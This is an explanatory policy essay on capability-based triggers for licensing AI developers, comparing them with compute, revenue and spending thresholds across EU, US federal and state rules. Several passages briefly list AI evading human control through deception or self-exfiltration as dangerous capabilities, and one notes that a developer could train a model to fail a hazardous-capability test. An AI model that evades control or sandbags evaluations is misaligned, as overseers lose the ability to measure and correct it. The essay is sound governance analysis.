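# Capability-based triggers for requiring an AI developer to hold a license

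## What does it mean to license an AI developer by what its models can do?

Capability-based licensing is a proposed way of regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in which a company that builds AI models would need a government's permission to continue its work once those models could do certain dangerous things, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. The computing power used to build a model and the size of the company would count at most as hints that the model has such capabilities. Proposals of this kind date from the spring of 2023. Most of their difficulties arise because the law applies to companies, but the license requirement depends on what a model can do, which nobody knows until the model has been built and tested.

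### A license and its relatives

A license is permission that a developer must have before carrying on a defined activity, and that an authority can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. (This is different from the copyright licenses under which firms release software.) Licensing is common in dangerous industries. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, lists air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as examples. In each, an operator typically gets permission first, then reports regularly to the government and follows rules that make the activity safer. Much of a license's force comes from the authority's power to withdraw it. For example, a European bank that loses its authorization can no longer operate as a bank.

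Registration requires less of a developer than licensing does. The legal scholar Hadfield (2026) describes it in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* as a formal requirement that people, firms or products be known to a government agency before they can legally take part in a jurisdiction. American makers of medical devices, for example, register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July 2023 Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national registry for the largest AI models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. To register, it would not have to pass a test or meet a standard.

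The line between registration and licensing is not sharp. Under Hadfield's scheme, the government could suspend a model's registration if serious risks came to light. Commercial buyers would have to check that the registration was valid, so a suspension could take the model off the market quickly. A scheme's label is also a poor guide to how it works. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which governs work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, uses the term "registration", but laboratories that register must also accept security assessments and inspections, which makes it close to a license.

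With notification, the developer tells the authority what it is doing, or that something has gone wrong, and carries on without waiting for an answer. Several US state AI measures require notification of safety incidents. California and Illinois usually allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

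People also use "licensing" more narrowly, to mean approving a single model. In drug approval, for example, a company submits one product with its test results, and the regulator decides whether that product may go on sale. Under such a system, a developer has few obligations until it has a model ready to release. A license to develop models applies earlier, and could require the developer to protect its models against theft and to assess the risks of a training run before starting it.

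Anderljung and colleagues discuss both versions, and note that a regulator could license either the activity or the entity that does it. They give several reasons why a license for release alone may come too late. Thieves can steal a model before release, or an insider can leak it. Developers use models internally and try them out on smaller groups first, so the line between development and deployment is blurry. Some models may never go on general release because the developer prefers to sell the models' output. Other industries require permission for development less often than for release, but in the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it.

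### The developer, the model and the duties

Debates about AI licensing tend to conflate the party being regulated, the object being tested, and the obligations that follow. The regulated party is a developer, an organization that can apply for a license, pay fines and lose the license, while the object tested is a model. One developer may have dozens of models, and several developers may have contributed to a single model, so a licensing rule has to specify how a finding about a model changes a developer's legal status. The fact that brings a developer under the requirement is usually called the trigger. Coverage means whether the rule applies to a given developer, and a legislature can decide this separately from what covered developers must do.

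The European Union's AI Act imposes heavier obligations for a general-purpose model once its training has used 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation). The company that provides the model must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. None of these duties requires the company to hold a license. The amount of computation used in training determines who is covered, and testing is required only afterward.

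Under a capability-based license, testing comes before coverage, because the result decides whether the developer needs a license. The test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. A regime can also require this evaluation of developers it already covers, and a developer that then tests badly has broken a rule, so a supervisor can pursue it. Mistakes are more serious when the evaluation decides coverage, because a developer whose model is wrongly found harmless stays outside the regime, where there may be no supervisor to notice.

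### Four kinds of trigger

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The best-known American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and most of the state bills that CSIS compared still refer to it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between that threshold and the European one. Compute is a proxy, meaning that it is easy to measure and stands in for the quantity the rule is really about.

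*Money or size* triggers depend on a developer's revenue or spending. California's law on frontier models (roughly, general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time) sets a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, and New York's final text adopted the same figure. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that revenue in the state laws only separates "large" frontier developers from the rest, whereas a federal draft called the Great American AI Act would require more than $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer at all. A Michigan bill would instead cover a developer that had spent over $5 million on compute for one model and over $100 million on compute for its models in the previous year.

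A *capability* trigger is based on something a model can do, and the capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rule starts to apply. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of capabilities that might count: enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

*Use* triggers depend on what someone uses the model for, such as screening job applicants or deciding on credit, regardless of its general abilities. The duties can fall on the employer or the bank as well as on the developer. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from 2021, followed this approach.

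Rules can combine these triggers. For example, the European AI Office can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, which brings its provider under the heavier duties. None of these triggers is tied to licensing. A legislature could require a license above a revenue threshold, or require only reporting above a capability threshold.

### Where the proposal came from

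At a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to name two or three reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Under this proposal, capability would determine both who needed a license and whether a licensed developer could release a given model.

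Senator Jon Ossoff then said that any such law would need a section defining its scope, and asked Altman to suggest a definition. Altman replied that the easiest threshold would be an amount of compute, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred capability thresholds, which he called harder to do but more accurate. When Ossoff asked which capabilities, Altman tried to defer the answer to a later letter. Pressed further, he suggested covering models that can manipulate what people believe or do and models that could help create novel biological agents. They did not discuss how to measure either capability. The first looks very hard to define, since advertisements and political speeches also change what people believe.

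Of the other witnesses, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI, largely through existing agencies. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release and an agency able to recall products, which is closer to approving models than to licensing firms. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a use-based law would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, but she also said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. Altman answered that he meant the license for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, or AI with something like the full range of human abilities, and not for the models of 2023.

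Six days later Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which extended the idea internationally. It suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI. That body would have authority over any effort above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold", and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed them. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits. At the hearing Altman had ranked capability above compute. The post leaves the choice open, but it proposes tracking compute and energy use to make the scheme workable.

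Anderljung and colleagues, writing in July 2023, gave the most detailed version of the proposal and were more cautious about it. They treat licensing as one option among several, alongside voluntary certification and a supervisory authority with power to fine. They think it is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and say that licensing the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk. They define a frontier model as one that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of the precautions they recommend come before anyone has tested the model. They also want developers to be able to tell in advance whether a planned model will fall under the rules, so they return to compute and offer 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple initial screen. Some of them would have preferred a definition that leaves out danger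 and covers any project aiming at new and broad capabilities.

These three sources are less independent than they look. OpenAI's chief executive is behind two of them, several of the white paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and the company's post thanks two of those authors, Miles Brundage and Jade Leung. Much of the early case for licensing therefore came from the industry that would hold the licenses, though that doesn't make the idea wrong. The white paper warns that a licensing regime could concentrate power in the companies that obtain a license, and that regulators who depend on industry expertise may drift towards industry's positions. Altman's emphasis had also changed by May 2025, when he stressed innovation in Senate testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from what he had said two years before.

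### Whether any country does this now

As of early December 2026, no country appears to require an AI developer to hold a license based on tests of what its model can do. The EU's AI Act adds duties for the largest models but does not require a permit. China registers algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes, while the United States has no AI-specific registration system. State laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

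The US federal government relies on promises from AI developers. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball presents this as a decision to stay with self-regulation. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, although the companies and the White House have since agreed on deadlines, including the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors.

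Bills now before Congress go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime and says it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current handling of new models. Strictly speaking, though, it is approval of individual models. The Ban Superintelligence Act comes closer to licensing developers, since a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits to laboratories that want to work on "advanced" AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The bill leaves the trigger largely to the department's secretary, who would define "advanced" and could move the threshold over time.

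### Three invented firms

Because there is no working example to study, it helps to have some imaginary developers on whom to try out a rule.

Firm A has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American compute threshold and thirty times the European one. The model is weak at hazardous tasks. Firm A would need a license under a compute trigger but not under a capability trigger, provided that the tests measure the model's abilities accurately.

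Firm B, which has 40 staff, used 10^24 FLOP to adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The adapted model is strong at hazardous biology. Firm B's own computing is a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one, and a firm of that size would probably also fall below a $500 million revenue threshold. A capability trigger would cover Firm B if somebody tested the model.

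Firm C is a third of the way through its first very large training run and has no finished model. Developers plan the compute for such runs carefully, so a compute trigger could cover Firm C based on its plans. A dangerous-capability evaluation would have to be run on a partly trained model, whose abilities may still change a good deal.

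## Why use capability instead of computing power or company size?

Licensing proposals for AI are aimed at models that can do severe harm or help people do it. The argument for a capability trigger is that training compute and company size are only loosely related to that ability, so a trigger based on either would cover some developers whose models are harmless and miss others whose models are dangerous.

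The case for using capability also assumes that capability tests are better than computing power or company size at identifying which developers should need a license. Advocates tend to leave this assumption unstated, and it isn't obviously true, since a loose proxy can still be more accurate than a bad test.

### What the law aims at

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, defines catastrophic risk by what a model does and how much harm results. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model providing help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion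 without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

But harm depends on more than capability. A capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore argues that the ideal threshold would be a level of risk, defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators already use such thresholds. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as reliably, so Koessler and colleagues settle for capability, which they consider a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

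### How closely compute tracks ability

Among models of one type, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, call the correlation strong. The correlation weakens when developers change how they build models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text.

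*Reasoning at run time* further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, and on many tasks it does better when given more computation to do so. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. It also finds that none of the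 EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice attaches any duty to run-time compute.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, which is usually larger. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If the same ratio held at the frontier, a developer could distill a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and the European thresholds. DistilBERT's teacher was a small language model by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models.

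A compute threshold that suits language models can be badly wrong for specialized biology models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. Toner and Fist give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. More advanced models of this kind could pose serious risks, although they have little in common with the general-purpose systems that most frontier proposals have in mind. Legislators can partly fix the mismatch by adding a separate threshold, as Biden's order did with 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, and it covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so it excludes narrow biology models however much compute they use. A capability trigger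 would have the same gap if it also applied only to general-purpose models.

These cases support the claim that compute triggers miss dangerous models, or at least very capable ones. There is less evidence that they also cover harmless developers. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, objects that a threshold set for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. She cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. No model on the market had crossed that threshold when Biden's order introduced it in 2023.

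But a model that uses 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will probably be more capable than one that uses 10^26 FLOP now, because training methods will have improved. If today's largest models are dangerous enough to license, most of those 200 models may be too. Toner and Fist note that "frontier AI" can mean either the most advanced models at a given time or all models above a fixed level of danger. Maldonado wants a capability-based definition that moves with the most advanced models and keeps the number covered small. If the goal is to license every model above a fixed level of danger, 200 may be the right number.

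### How fast a compute threshold goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. Suppose an ability takes C₀ FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. The number of years until a smaller amount, C₁, is enough is

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(g).

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

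The newest published rate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026). Its central estimate is 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, which gives 2.5 years instead of 2.1. Its range of 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year gives between 1.1 and 5.5 years.

Half the weight in this estimate goes to the falling cost of *running* models, because Tadepalli wanted to know how cheaply AI systems can do research work. The other half goes to three studies of training. Their simple average is just under twofold a year, which gives 3.5 years. These studies cover roughly the decade from 2012, so they mostly predate reasoning models.

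In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold every year, counting gains from post-training and better data. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he warns that his estimate might differ on another day. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which also includes post-training, gives about 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, but it covers only how fast developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached, and it relies partly on weights that its author chose by judgment.

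| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The data behind all these figures are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and calls the method quite unreliable. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track a long-term trend. The estimates also use general tests, such as science questions and software tasks, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for a dangerous ability, such as guiding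 an amateur through making a pathogen, falls at the same rate.

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, which could considerably slow the erosion of compute thresholds. In one experiment that Ho describes, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Tadepalli cites a related result that only 2.6-fold of a roughly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 did not depend on scale. If that is right, small developers benefit far less from this progress than the headline rates imply. This is less reassuring for the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because these improvements help most at large scale.

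A threshold of 10^26 FLOP plausibly becomes ten times too high to capture the same capabilities after one to three and a half years. Legislators could lower it regularly, but it would then cover more and more developers, and nobody knows how quickly it becomes outdated well enough to say how far to lower it.

### What compute does better

A developer knows its training compute in advance. Under a compute trigger, Firm C, which is still in the middle of its first large run, can tell from its budget whether it will need a license, but under a capability trigger it must wait for test results. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a developer can know whether it is covered the threshold's "determination time," and give two reasons why it matters. A developer that knows early can prepare, and some duties make no sense if they are imposed late. For instance, a regulator can hardly require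 careful handling of training data from a developer that learns it is covered only after training.

Compute also helps regulators identify which developers to oversee. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the large training runs of recent years needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments could track. Scaling laws, which relate the resources that go into a model to its performance, let officials roughly predict what a planned run would produce. Because large runs were expensive, compute-based rules covered few companies and spared startups without a special exemption. Caputo thinks reasoning models are eroding these advantages, but that a replacement should try to preserve them.

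Counting compute costs less than testing capabilities, but it has become more complicated. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who say post-training grew from about 1% of a model's compute to 10 to 20% by mid-2025. Legislators also have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, the compute lost in a failed run, and the compute of a model that keeps learning after release. Two states could decide differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered. Developers have a reason to pick the counting method that favors them most, which Toner and Fist compare to people splitting a large bank transaction into smaller ones to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit in the United States.

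Companies that run data centers may be able to confirm how much computing power a customer used, as Bommasani and colleagues note, but a regulator without access to their records has to trust the developer's count. An outsider with access to the finished model can repeat a capability test, so computing power is not always easier to check than capability.

The strongest argument for compute triggers is that they will probably cover the leading companies. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so companies that keep pushing the frontier will probably pass any fixed threshold soon. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize compute triggers but concede this point. The dangerous models that a compute trigger misses are therefore likely to come mostly from developers who are a year or more behind, or who adapt someone else's model.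 Those models matter less if the concern is the most advanced ability in the world than if it is any ability above a dangerous level. Even critics such as Ansari would keep compute as a first screen.

### Covering large developers by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both compute and capability as the main trigger. Ball was a policy researcher who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They propose to cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Their main point is that the law should apply to the company, as much of financial regulation does.

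Their comparison is between banks and drugs. A finished pill does not usually become more dangerous because its maker has a bad week, so regulators can approve it as a product. A failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking, because much of the danger arises from a firm's conduct:

- A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it.
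- It might fail to vet its staff, one of whom then sabotages its safety systems.
- It might use a model privately, for example to trade on financial markets, and never release it.
- It might own a highly autonomous model with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weak model that has such knowledge. Each might look tolerable in a separate test, and the two together might not.

A capability trigger also has problems, in their view. Experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Much of the purpose of regulation at this stage is to find that out, so it seems backwards for the law to apply only once someone has. Dangerous properties may first appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer that becomes regulated when it discovers a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look for one. This could be a serious problem, because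 the public currently depends on large developers to investigate their own models.

Not all of these points bear on the choice of trigger. The risks from a firm's conduct are a reason to impose duties on the whole firm once the law covers it, but a capability trigger can do that too, since a single dangerous model could bring its developer under rules on staff vetting, security and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves discuss a hybrid in which one large model subjects the whole firm to duties. A spending trigger does cover firms earlier and does not penalize them for testing their models, and a capability trigger has no built-in way to match either advantage.

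The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold would be to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such companies as one, for instance by using banking law's tests of common control, and that the few firms at the frontier would find it hard to hide the split.

They worry more about another objection, that a law covering only large spenders will miss dangerous abilities if these spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for developers of such models. They would still want special rules for the largest firms, and they suggest investing heavily in making infrastructure resilient.

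The falling cost of training weakens a spending threshold in much the same way as a compute threshold. As an ability takes less compute, it also takes less money, so a company can eventually develop it while staying below a threshold of $1 billion or 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes slowly. That group may change slowly, but companies outside it could still develop the same ability as training gets cheaper.

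### Comparing the kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at the request of California's governor, who had vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024. They judge four kinds of threshold by when the relevant value becomes known, how easily it can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it.

| Threshold looks at | Example | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Can spare firms too small to comply | Misses small firms with influential models, and takes in large firms that are only trying out AI |
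| The cost of a model | Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updates |
| The model | Results on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Matches a law against misuse | Known only after development, with no agreement on which tests to trust |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Matches a law against widespread disruption | Known only after release, and developers of open models may never learn it |

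One report advises lawmakers, by default, to choose the threshold that matches the purpose of the law. A law against the misuse of dangerous abilities should sort developers by test results, and a law to protect startups should use size. On that advice, a licensing law of the kind discussed here would use capability, though there are practical reasons not to. The report calls thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but leaves open which evaluations are trustworthy enough. It advises against using training compute alone and says it may work best as an initial filter. It also warns that a rule can fail if developers alone decide whether it applies to them, which could happen under any of the four kinds of threshold.

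Bommasani and colleagues criticize general measures of company size most strongly, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a hugely influential model. Anthropic and OpenAI also looked small by headcount. This criticism only partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan, because spending on AI research, unlike headcount, separates a developer from a large retailer experimenting with chatbots. A spending measure would still miss a capable newcomer that spends little.

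Koessler and colleagues rank capability above compute as a proxy for risk, but advocates of capability triggers can easily overstate the support this gives them. The paper recommends capability thresholds for deciding which safety measures a company needs before it trains or releases a model, and compute thresholds for identifying which models deserve scrutiny in the first place. Deciding who needs a license is closer to the second task. A legislature could follow the paper closely by using compute to decide which developers the law covers and capability to decide what those developers must do.

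### What lawmakers and companies choose now

Current American laws and bills mostly follow that division. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois matches California. New York's original law also covered distilled models, which addressed one of the clearest gaps in a compute trigger, and set a $100 million floor on compute costs. Maldonado recounts that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

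The FRONTIER Act also starts at 10^26 operations and then adds two tiers. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Both tiers count a company's affiliates, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the thresholds by splitting up. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Very large developers must also undergo assessments by licensed outside verifiers. Capability therefore matters under the bill only for developers that already meet the compute and financial thresholds.

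The bill requires an official in the Commerce Department to review these numbers at least every two years, and lets the official raise them but not lower them. Yet it also tells the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Those advances call for a lower compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, the threshold must come down. In the two years between reviews, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about sixfold at Tadepalli's rate and a hundredfold at Ho's. An official who concluded that 2 × 10^25 operations were now enough for a catastrophic model could not lower the threshold to that level under this provision.

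A rule that only allows the compute threshold to rise makes more sense if the main worry is Maldonado's, that the law will come to cover hundreds of ordinary developers. Raising the threshold exempts more of them but also lets through dangerous models that were trained more efficiently, and lowering it does the reverse. No single compute figure can correct both errors, which is perhaps the best practical argument for using capability. The EU's AI Act gives officials more discretion, since the Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and a developer above it can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

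The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic itself would be covered. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually. Anthropic says the aim is to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, so the numbers serve as proxies for capability. It adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall over time, and that it may then make sense to switch to a threshold based on capabilities.

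### Firms A and B under each trigger

Firm A's model (3 × 10^26 FLOP) is weak at hazardous tasks, while Firm B's adapted open-weight model (10^24 FLOP) is strong at hazardous biology. In the table, Firm B's revenue and spending are assumed to be small.

| Trigger | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Missed on its own compute |
| 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed on its own compute |
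| Over $1 billion a year on AI research (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Covered if it spends that much | Missed |
| SB 53's strictest rules | Covered if revenue is high enough | Missed |
| FRONTIER Act's "large" tier | Covered if revenue and spending are high enough | Missed |
| Anthropic's criteria | Covered if revenue or spending is high enough | Missed |
| Dangerous capability in biology | Not covered, if the tests are accurate | Covered, if somebody tests the model |

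Whether a pure compute trigger covers Firm B depends on whether it counts the compute used to train the original model. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of that compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a firm that counts only its own work will nearly always stay below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run together with later modifications. If Firm B's starting model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the adapted version could count as a frontier model, provided it was still general enough. Firm B would still fall outside the two tiers because it has neither the revenue nor the spending to qualify.

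The capability trigger gives the intended answer for both firms, but only because the example stipulates what their models can do. In practice, Firm A would have to show that its model is weak at hazardous tasks, not just poorly tested. Firm B might never have run a biology test, and it would have a reason to avoid running one if a bad result meant that it needed a license.

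## How can a capability threshold be written into a rule?

A licensing law needs wording that a developer can apply to its own model beforehand and that a court can apply afterward. "Strong at hazardous biology" is clear enough for sorting imaginary firms but too vague for a law. In the United States, courts can refuse to enforce a penalty under a law that does not give fair notice, meaning that it is so vague that people cannot tell whether it applies to them. Legislators and companies have worded capability thresholds in several ways, some of which would be much more informative to a developer than others.

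### As capable as the best models

The EU's AI Act reserves its heavier duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold is therefore relative and rises whenever someone releases a more advanced model. The definition does not mention danger, so a model could presumably meet it by excelling at translation and mathematics.

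A developer cannot tell from Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act which models count as the most advanced, which capabilities to compare, or what happens if its model matches the most advanced models in one field but is behind them in the rest. The Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" but does not name any.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the European Commission can also decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the types of input and output (such as biological sequences), benchmark results and the number of users. The annex gives the criteria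 no weights, so a developer cannot calculate a score for its own model. Most developers can just look at their training compute, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

### Able to contribute to a named harm

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by its dangerous capabilities. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in a wide range of applications. It also had to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks,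 and evading human control. These closely resemble the examples in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

The order's definition applied regardless of a model's safeguards, so a developer could not escape it by training its model to refuse dangerous requests. It also covered models that could easily be modified to reach the dangerous level. This is important for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards or train it further. But a developer then has to consider what others could turn its model into, as well as what the model can already do.

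The text shows what officials feared but gives no way to measure it. A developer would not know how far a barrier must fall to be "substantially" lower, or lower than what. To decide who had to report to the government, the order used technical conditions instead of this wording. It required the Commerce Department to write those conditions and set compute thresholds to apply until then.

### As good as a reference model

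SB 1047, the California frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, once contained an equivalence clause. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. The comparison would use common benchmarks of general performance. The drafters wanted to cover capable models that more efficient methods would later produce with less compute.

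This clause was more exact than the European wording because its reference point stayed fixed in 2024. A developer could also have applied it before training, using scaling laws to predict performance. But finding a model to compare with would have been harder, since few if any models had passed 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and the clause did not specify which benchmarks to use.

General benchmark scores are a weak guide to how dangerous a model is, but developers advertise these scores, so few would hold them down to avoid needing a license. A high score on a test of hazardous biology has no such commercial value, and a developer could lower it by training the model to fail that test.

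A law could instead name one test and a pass mark. This is the most precise wording, and probably the quickest to go out of date. A legislator in 2023 might have chosen MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4. A pass mark of 84% would have covered GPT-4, but it would also have covered Phi-4, a model small enough to run on one good graphics card, for which Microsoft reported a score of 84.8% in December 2024.

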